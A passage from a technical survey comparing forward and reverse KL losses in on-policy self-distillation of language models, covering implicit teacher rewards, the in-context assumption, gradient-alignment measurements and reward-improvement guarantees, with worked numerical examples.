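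$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(\log Z - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla_\theta J.$$

$\log Z$ is the same for every response, so it drops out of the gradient as a baseline does. A gradient descent step on this loss follows the policy gradient exactly, scaled by $1/\beta$.

Forward KL averages over the teacher's responses, but the same average can run over the student's responses if each one carries the weight $\pi^*/\pi$:

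$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = -\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

When $r$ can only be 0 or 1, the exponential is a straight line in disguise, $e^{r/\beta} = 1 + (e^{1/\beta}-1)\,r$. The constant 1 drops out again, leaving

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = -\frac{e^{1/\beta}-1}{Z}\,\nabla_\theta J.$$

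Adhinarta and colleagues prove both results as one proposition. The proposition also covers ordinary fine-tuning on responses sampled from $\pi^*$, which minimises the same forward KL. For the student with a 20% success rate and $\beta = 0.5$, the scaling factors are 2 for reverse KL and 2.8 for forward KL, so the two losses differ only in how far they move the student.

With many prompts, forward KL no longer matches reward maximisation exactly. Each prompt still contributes a step in its own policy-gradient direction, but the step is scaled by a factor containing $Z$, which depends on how often the student solves the prompt. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 4.8 for a prompt with a 5% success rate and 0.9 for one with 95%, so forward KL gives hard prompts more weight than $J$ does. Reverse KL has the factor $1/\beta$ for every prompt, so it keeps the same relative weights as $J$.

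The proof concerns whole responses, whereas SDPO and OPSD compare teacher and student one token at a time. As a token-level example, suppose the student succeeds 20% of the time from its current state and has two possible next tokens. It picks token A with probability 0.25 and then succeeds 50% of the time, or token B with probability 0.75 and then succeeds 10% of the time. The true advantages are +0.3 for A and −0.1 for B. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal teacher gives A a probability of 0.35, so the log-ratios of teacher to student are +0.32 for A and −0.14 for B. These are close to the true advantages, as SDPO requires. As $\beta$ increases, each log-ratio gets closer to the advantage divided by $\beta$.

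### Graded rewards

If responses can earn partial credit, reverse KL to the optimal teacher still follows the policy gradient, because its derivation doesn't require rewards to be 0 or 1. The forward KL derivation does require this. With general rewards, the forward KL weights grow exponentially with the reward, so they exaggerate the difference between a good response and an excellent one.

This example has three possible responses and $\beta = 0.25$. The student's expected reward is 0.35. The last two columns show the weight each loss puts on making a response more likely, minus the average weight.

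| Response | Reward | Student | Optimal teacher | Weight, reverse KL | Weight, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 1 | 0.10 | 0.57 | +2.6 | +4.7 |
| Half correct | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.39 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

The half-correct response is better than the student's average, so the policy gradient and reverse KL both give it a positive weight. Forward KL gives it a negative weight because the teacher produces it less often than the student does. Both KL losses are minimised when the student equals the teacher, but they update the student differently along the way. This difference doesn't matter for unit tests scored as pass or fail, but it does for a program that earns credit for each test it passes or an essay marked out of ten.

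### Every teacher implies a reward

The formula for the optimal teacher also works backwards:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so anyone who has both models can recover the reward up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. In the example with a 20% success rate and $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is +0.70 for correct responses and −0.30 for wrong ones. The gap of 1 equals the difference in reward. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same identity underlies Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method for training on human preferences without a separate reward model.

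We can replace $\pi^*$ with any teacher $q$, even a model with a misleading comment in its prompt. The *implicit reward* of $q$ is $r_q(y) = \log\big(q(y)/\pi(y)\big)$. The optimal teacher for this reward at $\beta = 1$ is $\pi \cdot (q/\pi)$, which equals $q$. So every teacher is optimal for some reward, as long as it gives some probability to everything the student might write. Minimising reverse KL to $q$ always follows the policy gradient of $r_q$.

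This guarantees very little, because distillation maximises *a* reward even when the teacher is terrible. How useful the result is depends on whether $r_q$ ranks responses the way the intended reward does.

The implicit reward isn't unique. Hübotter and colleagues describe SDPO as maximising $\log q$ plus an entropy bonus. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, use the reward $\log q - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a KL penalty towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can be any model. These descriptions split the same loss differently between a reward and a penalty, and they all have the same best student. A claim about the reward that the teacher implies therefore means little unless it specifies the reference.

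The covariance between an implicit reward and the true reward measures how useful the implicit reward is. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) studies teachers made by raising the model's own response probabilities to a power $\alpha$, which favours responses that are already likely under the model. As $\alpha$ increases, the teacher's expected true reward changes at a rate equal to this covariance. Increasing $\alpha$ therefore helps when the likely responses tend to be correct and hurts when they tend to be wrong. Agrawal and colleagues derive a related condition for training steps towards teachers that aren't optimal.

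### When the implied reward is right, and when it is wrong

The best case is a teacher trained by reward maximisation. Feng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on maths and used the log-ratio of the two versions as a reward for other students. One student, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a maths contest, before this training. The small teacher scored only 51.3% after its own reinforcement learning. Ordinary distillation towards that teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%, while training on the log-ratio raised it to 63.1%. The log-ratio evidently contained information about what earns reward that the teacher's answers did not.

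*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a good implicit reward with a bad one. In the good case, the teacher was the student's own starting model after reinforcement learning, so it plausibly approximated $\pi^*$. Distillation raised the student's accuracy on AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%, near the teacher's 39.3%. In the bad case, Qwen3-4B taught the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Accuracy rose a little, from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition. The teacher hit the limit in 2.1% of its responses and showed no severe repetition.

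Cui and colleagues traced the collapse to the implicit reward. Before any training, they ranked the student's responses by their average log-ratio. Correct and shorter responses ranked higher with the good teacher, while overlong, repetitive ones ranked higher with Qwen3-4B. This is plausibly because repetition is easy to predict once it has begun, so even a model that would never start repeating itself gives high probability to the next repeat. When they excluded from the loss any response that reached the length limit, average accuracy improved by 3.08 points.

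Even a teacher trained to maximise a real reward is reliable only where its training measured that reward. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained teachers from Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems and distilled each one back into Qwen3-8B. The students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on the easier benchmarks. On harder contest problems, the students scored 8.6 points below the original model and the teachers 11.4 points below it. The students may have inherited some of this drop from their teachers, but they still fell by 3.0 points on the contests when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, a stronger teacher on most of the tests. The equality between matching the teacher and maximising reward is guaranteed only for the prompts in the loss.

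### The in-context assumption

Nobody can construct the optimal teacher without the reward. Self-distillation relies on feedback in the prompt producing something similar. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, state this as an explicit assumption. Their method gives the teacher an expert's demonstration $c$ for each prompt $x$, and the *in-context assumption* is that

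$$\pi(y\mid x, c) \approx \pi^*(y\mid x).$$

If this holds, the log-ratio of the model's probabilities with and without the demonstration is approximately the true reward, up to scale and a constant, and minimising reverse KL updates the model as a policy gradient would.

Shenfeld and colleagues break the assumption into two conditions that they can check. The teacher should earn about as much reward as $\pi^*$, and it should be about as close to the current policy as $\pi^*$ is. The second condition excludes a teacher that only copies the demonstration. They tested the conditions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task that requires choosing the right tool call. The model solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and 100% with one. They also read 50 of the teacher's responses and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats,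 compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations.

These results are encouraging, but they don't establish the assumption. The 0.68 nats is only smaller than the figure for one alternative, and settling the matter would require a comparison with $\pi^*$ itself. A success rate of 100% also doesn't show which correct responses the teacher prefers. Suppose a student solves a problem by method A 15% of the time, by method B 5% of the time, and fails otherwise. The optimal teacher keeps the ratio of A to B at three to one, because both earn a reward of 1. A teacher that has just read a demonstration of method B might write B 80% of the time, A 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 10% of the time. This teacher is right far more often than the student, but if we scale its implicit reward so that a wrong answer gets 0 and method B gets 1, method A gets only about 0.35. The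 student therefore learns to prefer the demonstrated method as well as to be correct.

The practical results also support the theory less than they seem to. The derivation requires reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL worked best in training.

### Testing the assumption with gradients

If a teacher is close to optimal, its distillation gradient should point in roughly the same direction as the policy gradient. Adhinarta and colleagues measured both gradients for OPSD on maths and SDPO on programming. They ran each method's training loop with a learning rate of zero to keep the model fixed, and averaged the gradients over many batches and four random seeds. Their reference was a GRPO gradient computed on problems outside the training set.

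They then took the *cosine similarity* of each training gradient $g$ with the reference. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The sign matters because a small step of size $\eta$ changes the expected reward on the held-out problems by

$$J_{\text{held}}(\theta + \eta g) - J_{\text{held}}(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle\nabla_\theta J_{\text{held}}(\theta),\, g\rangle.$$

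A negative similarity means that a small enough step along $g$ lowers the reward. Testing on held-out problems is stricter than the theory requires, since the proposition implies agreement only on the training prompts. GRPO gradients from the same training problems show how much agreement a direct method achieves.

For maths, they tried six variants of OPSD on each model. The variants differed in whether the teacher was in "thinking" mode (writing long reasoning before it answers) and in which reference solution it saw, if any. The table gives the range over these variants. The ± values are jackknife errors, which measure how much the result changes when one seed is left out.

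| Task and model | GRPO | Self-distillation | Noise scale of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-1.7B | +0.018 ± 0.047 | −0.205 to −0.087 (± 0.057–0.068) | 3.58 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | +0.060 ± 0.050 | −0.145 to −0.076 (± 0.041–0.064) | 3.44 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | +0.118 ± 0.050 | −0.172 to −0.157 (± 0.011–0.020) | 3.67 |
| Maths, Qwen3-14B | +0.166 ± 0.029 | −0.093 to −0.067 (± 0.014–0.025) | 3.74 |
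| Maths, OLMo-3-7B | +0.026 ± 0.021 | +0.051 to +0.062 (± 0.028–0.054) | 4.03 |
| Code, Qwen3-8B | +0.121 ± 0.011 | −0.167 ± 0.063 | 1.97 |
| Code, Qwen3-14B | +0.070 ± 0.042 | +0.013 ± 0.112 | 3.15 |
| Code, OLMo-3-7B | +0.422 ± 0.091 | +0.062 ± 0.028 | 2.00 |

All 24 OPSD variants on the Qwen3 models have negative similarity, between −0.205 and −0.067, while GRPO has positive similarity on all four models. On code, SDPO is less aligned than GRPO on all three models, though its similarity is clearly negative on only one. Adhinarta and colleagues conclude that the model with privileged information in its prompt does not approximate the optimal teacher.

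The *noise scale* in the last column is the variance of a gradient across seeds divided by the squared length of the average gradient. It is at most 0.05 for OPSD and SDPO, so their gradients are almost the same across seeds. For GRPO it ranges from 1.97 to 4.11. Pure noise would give about 4, because averaging over four independent seeds leaves a quarter of the variance. By this measure, the maths reference gradients are mostly noise. For Qwen3-8B the noise scale is 3.67, so only about 8% of the average gradient's squared length is signal.

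Random noise in the reference tends to shrink similarities towards zero, so the real disagreement on Qwen3-8B could be several times larger in magnitude than −0.16. But the 24 negative results are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The six variants for each model share one noisy reference, so they are closer to four measurements than to 24, and some of the values for the two smallest models are within two error bars of zero. For OLMo on maths, the reference is indistinguishable from noise. The similarities, including GRPO's, are all slightly positive and most are about as large as their errors, so that experiment supports neither side.

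The reference is also a GRPO gradient rather than the exact gradient of $J$, which gives GRPO an advantage because any bias it has appears on both sides of the comparison. Even so, Adhinarta and colleagues computed the reference with thinking mode off, and when GRPO trained with thinking mode on, its similarity to that reference was between −0.014 and +0.008 on the Qwen3 models. Those gradients were also nearly all noise, so the result could reflect a real difference between the modes or too few samples.

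A low similarity doesn't necessarily mean a bad teacher, either. OPSD's cap on the loss, SDPO's top-$K$ approximation and the token-by-token comparison all change the gradient. These changes alone would reduce even an optimal teacher's alignment, though they probably wouldn't reverse the gradient's direction.

The most serious limit is that the measurement covers only the starting model and a very small step. Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off scored 19.3% on three maths contests. OPSD with a thinking teacher and the correct reference solution raised this to 33.1%, despite a similarity of −0.160, while GRPO, with a similarity of +0.118, reached 23.7%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions had a similarity of −0.075 and reached 50.0%. Adhinarta and colleagues attribute the OPSD gain to students picking up the teacher's thinking style, and their ablations support this. Such a change may lower the reward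 at first and raise it later, once the student can finish the longer reasoning it has begun to write. The optimiser in these runs, AdamW, also rescales each parameter's update separately, so even the first real step does not follow the gradient they measured.

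## Which divergence is minimised, and whether reward then rises

With an optimal teacher and pass-or-fail rewards, forward and reverse KL both follow the policy gradient. Real teachers aren't optimal, and the usual assumption is only that the teacher gap $\Delta$ isn't negative. If $\Delta$ is positive, a small step towards the teacher on forward KL makes the student a little better under idealised conditions. Reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence can each make the student worse, even when the teacher is clearly better and the gradient is free of noise.

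Treating a whole response as a single choice from a list shows what the divergence alone does, because no early token can then affect what happens later.

### The ideal step

A training method has *monotonic policy improvement* if each of its updates, in an idealised form, raises the expected reward $J$. Agrawal and colleagues name several classical algorithms that aim for this property, including natural policy gradient and trust-region policy optimization. Without it, an update can fail to raise $J$ even under ideal conditions. Methods that have the property can still fail to raise $J$ in practice, because real updates are noisy and not very small.

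Their ideal update is a small *natural gradient* step. An ordinary gradient step lowers the loss as fast as possible for a given change in the parameters. But the same change in the parameters may alter the policy a lot in one place and hardly at all in another. The natural gradient instead lowers the loss as fast as possible for a given change in the policy's probabilities:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,F(\theta)^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta), \qquad F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)^\top\big].$$

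Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the probabilities.

The simplest policy has one adjustable score per response and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Let $g(y)$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the probability of response $y$, and let $\bar g$ be its average over the student's responses. The natural gradient step then gives

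$$\pi'(y) = \pi(y) - \eta\,\pi(y)\big(g(y) - \bar g\big) + O(\eta^2).$$

A response loses probability if its $g$ is above average and gains probability if it is below. (Strictly, $F$ has no inverse here, because adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Every solution of the corresponding equation gives the same new probabilities, so this does no harm.)

### What decides the sign

Forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon all belong to the family of *f-divergences*. These compare a teacher $q$ with a student $\pi$ through the ratio $u(y) = q(y)/\pi(y)$:

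$$D_f(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,f\big(u(y)\big),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Differentiating with respect to $\pi(y)$ gives $g = f(u) - u f'(u)$. To find the effect on reward, multiply the change in each response's probability by its reward and add up the results. This is Proposition 1 of Agrawal and colleagues:

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) - \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(y),\,g(y)\big) + O(\eta^2).$$

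For a small enough step, the reward rises if the covariance is negative and falls if it is positive. The gap $\Delta$ doesn't appear in the formula and in general doesn't determine the covariance's sign.

| Loss | $g$, up to a constant | Change in $J$ per unit of $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL or forward cross-entropy | $-u$ | $\mathrm{Cov}(r, u) = \Delta$ |
| Reverse KL | $-\log u$ | $\mathrm{Cov}(r, \log u)$ |
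| Jensen–Shannon | $-\tfrac12\log(1+u)$ | $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, \log(1+u))$ |

The first row is the exception. Since $\pi u = q$, the average of $r \cdot u$ over the student's responses is the teacher's expected reward, and the average of $u$ is 1. The covariance is therefore the teacher's expected reward minus the student's, which is $\Delta$.

Agrawal and colleagues summarise their result as a failure of self-distillation with f-divergences. That is too broad, because forward KL is itself an f-divergence, with $f(u) = u\log u$, and it doesn't fail. It is the only f-divergence, up to scale, for which a positive $\Delta$ is always enough. For any other, $g$ is a curved function of $u$, and there are rewards for which the curve and a straight line give opposite signs.

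Reverse KL replaces the ratio with its logarithm, which compresses large ratios and stretches small ones. If the teacher makes one response six times as likely as the student does and another one-ninth as likely, the log-ratios are +1.79 and −2.20. Reverse KL therefore responds more strongly to responses the teacher makes less likely than to those it makes more likely, which does damage when one of the less likely responses is fairly good.

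### A better teacher that makes the student worse

Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can happen with an example of three responses:

| Response | Reward | Student | Teacher | Ratio $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6.00 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.30 |

The student's expected reward is $0.05 + 0.225 = 0.275$ and the teacher's is $0.30 + 0.025 = 0.325$, so $\Delta = 0.05$. For reverse KL, the average log-ratio of student to teacher is 0.768, and its covariance with the reward is $0.405 - 0.275 \times 0.768 \approx 0.194$, which is positive, so the reward falls.

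The next table shows how fast each quantity changes with $\eta$. The reverse-KL row comes from the paper's calculation. The other rows, which aren't in the paper, apply the same formula to its example.

| Natural gradient step on | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward (policy gradient) | +0.036 | +0.101 | −0.138 | +0.087 |
| Forward cross-entropy | +0.250 | −0.400 | +0.150 | +0.050 |
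| Jensen–Shannon | +0.035 | −0.103 | +0.068 | −0.017 |
| Reverse KL | +0.128 | −0.643 | +0.515 | −0.194 |

The losses have different scales, so the signs in the last column are more meaningful than the sizes. The teacher hardly ever writes the mediocre response, so all three distillation losses move probability from it to the excellent and bad responses. Each unit moved to the excellent response gains half a point of reward, and each unit moved to the bad one loses half a point, so a step raises reward only if more than half of the moved probability goes to the excellent response. Forward cross-entropy sends 62.5% there, Jensen–Shannon 34% and reverse KL 20%.

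Under reverse KL, the excellent response grows at a relative rate of 2.56 and the bad one at 1.03. But the bad response starts with ten times as much probability, so it gains about four times as much probability overall. Under forward cross-entropy, the relative rates are 5 and 0.3, a large enough difference for the excellent response to gain more.

Forward cross-entropy still makes the bad response more likely, because the teacher writes it 65% of the time and the student only 50%. Of the four steps, only the policy gradient makes it less likely. The guarantee is about average reward, so a student can still pick up its teacher's faults as long as the gains elsewhere are larger. That could be a serious problem if the bad response were harmful and not just useless.

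The failure doesn't depend on partial credit. Suppose a student solves a problem by its usual method 19% of the time and by a second method 1% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. A teacher that has read a reference solution by the second method uses the usual method 1% of the time and the second method 29% of the time. The teacher succeeds 30% of the time and the student 20%, but a reverse-KL step lowers the student's success rate by 0.40 per unit of $\eta$. The step moves a lot of probability away from the usual method because the teacher rarely uses it, and 91% of that probability goes to wrong answers because the student produces them so often.

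These examples need a large mismatch. When $u$ is close to 1, $\log u$ is close to $u - 1$, and all three losses agree apart from their scale. In the three-response example, reverse KL raises the reward if a mixture of 10% teacher and 90% student replaces the teacher, and this holds until the teacher's share reaches about 14%. Averaging the log-probabilities of the teacher and the current student doesn't have this effect, because it shrinks every log-ratio by the same factor and leaves the sign of the covariance unchanged.

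### When reverse KL is the safer choice

Earlier work on reinforcement learning seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021) studied algorithms that estimate the value $Q(a)$ of every action and then move the policy towards a target proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a positive constant. They proved that lowering the reverse KL to this target improves the policy, even if the KL falls only on average over a suitable weighting of the states. They also constructed an example where lowering the forward KL makes the policy worse, although a large enough reduction improves the policy under further assumptions.

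The two results are compatible because the targets are different. Chan and colleagues build theirs from the values, so its log-probabilities rank actions by how good they are. For a single choice with known rewards, the reverse KL to such a target is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(J(\pi) + \tau\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. Any reduction in reverse KL, by whatever route, must raise the reward plus an entropy bonus, which is the quantity in which Chan and colleagues measure improvement. The optimal teacher has the same advantage for the same reason. It changes only the length of the policy gradient, and Wang and colleagues, whose teachers came from GRPO, measured distillation gradients about 60% as long as those from reinforcement learning.

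The right direction of KL therefore depends on what we know about the teacher. Reverse KL is safer if we know that the teacher's log-probabilities follow the reward, while forward KL is safer, at least for natural gradient steps, if we know only that the teacher's average reward is higher than the student's. In self-distillation, we usually know only that the average is higher. Relying on the in-context assumption means claiming that the log-probabilities follow the reward, and the gradient measurements of Adhinarta and colleagues give reason to doubt that claim.

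### The path to the teacher

If the teacher is fixed and the student can represent any distribution, each of these losses is minimised only when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. In the three-response example, the student therefore ends with an expected reward of 0.325 whichever loss it minimises, and the losses differ only in how the student's distribution changes during training.

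With very small natural gradient steps, minimising forward cross-entropy moves the policy from $\pi$ to $q$ along the weighted average $(1-s)\,\pi + s\,q$, where $s$ rises from 0 to 1. Minimising reverse KL moves it along the geometric average, which is proportional to $\pi^{1-s}q^{s}$. Both reach a given value of $s$ after the same amount of training.

| Progress $s$ | Reward, forward cross-entropy | Reward, reverse KL |
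|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.239 |
| 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.234 |
| 0.75 | 0.313 | 0.265 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

Under reverse KL, the reward drops to about 0.232 and doesn't return to its starting value until $s$ is about 0.8, so a student that stopped training halfway would be worse than when it started. A student with too little capacity may never reach the teacher, and then the choice of divergence also affects where it ends up, as Liu and colleagues emphasise.

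In self-distillation, the teacher is often the current student with feedback in its prompt, so it changes as the student does. *SR-OPSD* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the texts on which the two are compared also change. A temporary drop in performance can then become permanent. If the student gets worse, the teacher may too. The assumption $\Delta \ge 0$ only compares the two, so it can hold in every round while both decline.

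A moving teacher can also help. Suppose the feedback keeps multiplying the relative probabilities of the three responses by the same factors of 6, 1/9 and 1.3. A student trained with reverse KL goes through the same dip but then continues past the original teacher towards the excellent response, which has the largest factor. Freezing the teacher, as OPSD does, prevents the teacher and student from declining together, but it also rules out this further progress.

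### DistIL's loss and its guarantee

DistIL, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, adds up the forward cross-entropy over all positions of a response and averages the total over prompts $x$ and the student's own responses $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DistIL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\Big[\sum_t\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s_t)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher's next-token distribution, which the update treats as constant. The inner sum is an average over tokens $a$ drawn from the teacher, so the training program can estimate it from tokens the teacher samples, without knowing the teacher's probabilities. The teacher could therefore be a human expert or a commercial model that returns only text, whereas SDPO's loss requires the teacher's probabilities.

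Its guarantee, Proposition 4, is the forward-KL row of the first table extended to policies with shared parameters:

$$J(\pi_{\theta'}) = J(\pi_\theta) + \eta\,\Delta + O(\eta^2).$$

The proposition assumes a fixed teacher, a smooth policy, a natural gradient step and a fixed distribution of states. It also assumes that the student can move in the teacher's direction. The proof in the appendix requires a single vector $w$ of parameter changes that satisfies

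$$\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} - 1 = w^\top\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

for every prompt and every response. Given this condition, the proof is short. The gradient of the cross-entropy is $-\sum_y \pi_T\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Because $\sum_y\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta = 0$, it also equals $-\sum_y(\pi_T-\pi_\theta)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Substituting the condition turns this into $-F(\theta)w$. The natural gradient step is therefore exactly $\eta w$, which changes each response's probability by $\eta(\pi_T - \pi_\theta)$ to first order and the expected reward by $\eta\Delta$.

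The guarantee depends on the condition given in the paper's appendix. The main text states a different condition, with $\log\pi_T - \log\pi_\theta$ on the left side, which can't be right. When both sides are averaged over the student's responses, the left side is minus the reverse KL and the right side is zero, so the condition could hold only if the student already matched the teacher.

In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result from an update in which the student maximises the forward-KL objective minus a penalty for moving away from its current policy. The solution is $(\pi + \eta q)/(1+\eta)$, so for a single choice the reward rises by exactly $\eta\Delta/(1+\eta)$. They also show that the guarantee fails for tasks with several steps, where an action that helps the teacher may not help a student that has to finish the response alone.

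### How much of the guarantee survives in practice

Agrawal and colleagues call the condition on the student mild for expressive models. It holds exactly for a softmax with a separate score for every response. It is demanding for a neural network, because one vector $w$ has to produce the right change for every response to every prompt, and there are far more responses than parameters. If no such vector exists, the step makes the closest change the student can represent, which may affect reward differently.

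In the three-response example, suppose the student can't yet change how often it writes the excellent response, and its one parameter only moves probability between the mediocre response and the bad one. The teacher writes the mediocre response much less often and the bad one more often, so a forward cross-entropy step moves probability from mediocre to bad. The reward falls by 0.14 per unit of $\eta$ because the student has learned only the harmful part of the teacher's behaviour.

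The natural gradient is just as important, but ordinary training doesn't use it. DistIL's practical version uses a PPO-style update, which restrains large policy changes but doesn't compute $F^{-1}$. *OPSRD* (2026), which studies self-distillation from a teacher in an assigned role, gives the ordinary derivatives with respect to each softmax score. Without a temperature factor, they are $\pi - q$ for forward KL and $\pi\,(\log(\pi/q) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q))$ for reverse KL.

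An ordinary gradient step on forward cross-entropy therefore adds $\eta(q - \pi)$ to the scores. The softmax then multiplies each change by the response's current probability, which slows the change in probability for the rare excellent response. In the three-response example, the reward now falls by 0.052 per unit of $\eta$ under forward cross-entropy, 0.018 under Jensen–Shannon and 0.131 under reverse KL. Only the policy gradient still raises it, by 0.030. With ordinary gradients, even forward cross-entropy can therefore lower the reward when the teacher is better.

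This makes Adhinarta and colleagues' gradient measurements harder to interpret. In the same example, the cosine similarity between the forward cross-entropy step and the policy gradient is −0.60, even though the teacher earns more reward than the student. A negative similarity is good evidence that a teacher isn't optimal, but it doesn't show that the teacher is worse than the student.

Forward KL has another advantage under ordinary gradients when the student almost never chooses a token. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the student gives it 0.001. The correction to the token's score is 0.099 for forward KL, 0.0047 for reverse KL and 0.0020 for Jensen–Shannon. Sun and colleagues show in a plot that, as the student's probability approaches zero, the forward-KL correction levels off at a positive value while the other two vanish. This matters when the feedback suggests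 something that the student would rarely produce on its own.

The gradient of reverse KL can be arbitrarily large on tokens to which the teacher gives almost no probability. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* proves that, as a result, no universal constant limits how much the average reverse-KL update changes when the sampled responses change slightly. Such a constant does exist for forward KL. The theorem doesn't imply that reverse-KL training is usually unstable.

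The measured differences between forward and reverse KL are smaller than these examples might suggest. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with each, using larger models as teachers. The scores were within two points on four maths benchmarks, and forward KL scored 3.0 to 4.3 points higher on three measures from HumanEval, a coding benchmark. They conclude that the two perform about equally well. Final scores can't rule out a dip during training, but they suggest that the worst cases for reverse KL are uncommon, at least with strong external teachers.

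### The likelihood of success

Agrawal and colleagues offer a second argument for forward cross-entropy, which concerns the chance of solving a problem in several attempts. Take one prompt with pass-or-fail rewards. Let $P_S$ be the student's probability of success and $P_T$ the teacher's. Proposition 5 states that

$$\sum_y q(y)\log\pi(y) \;\le\; P_T\log P_S.$$

The left side is minus the forward cross-entropy over whole responses. A correct response $y$ cannot be more probable than all correct responses together, so $\log\pi(y) \le \log P_S$. The teacher's correct responses have total probability $P_T$, and wrong responses add terms that are zero or negative. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore raises a lower bound on the student's log-probability of success, weighted by the teacher's success rate.

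The bound is very loose for long responses, because the cross-entropy can't fall below the teacher's entropy. If the teacher's entropy averages 0.3 nats per token, the cross-entropy of a 1,000-token response is at least 300. With $P_T = 0.9$, the bound then guarantees only that $P_S$ is at least $e^{-333}$, even for a student that matches the teacher perfectly. The bound also takes the cross-entropy over responses that the teacher wrote, whereas DistIL's loss uses the student's responses.

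A tighter bound is easy to get. Merging all correct responses into one outcome and all wrong ones into another can't increase the KL divergence, and this leads to

$$P_T\log\frac{1}{P_S} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) + \log 2.$$

The bound no longer includes the teacher's entropy, apart from a term of at most 0.69 nats. With a fixed teacher, forward KL and this cross-entropy have the same gradient, so the tighter bound supports the same training step.

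Proposition 7 shows that reverse KL can violate the original inequality. In its example, the teacher succeeds with probability $2\delta$ and the student with probability $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.01$, the inequality requires a value of at least 0.092, but the reverse KL is only 0.0031. The forward KL, 0.0039, is also too small. Forward cross-entropy satisfies the inequality here only because it includes the teacher's entropy, which has no effect on the gradient.

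Forward and reverse KL differ in how strongly they penalise a student that rarely succeeds. Suppose there is one correct and one wrong response, and the teacher gives the correct one half the time but the student only once in a million attempts. The forward KL is 6.2 and grows without limit as the student's success rate approaches zero, while the reverse KL is 0.69 and never rises above that. Reverse KL therefore puts much less pressure on a student to learn something it almost never does, and adding a constant cannot fix this.

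The link to repeated attempts comes from Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. If a model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is $\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$. Its gradient, divided by $k$, is $(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$. Adding these up gives a geometric series:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k \;=\; \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p \;=\; \nabla\log p.$$

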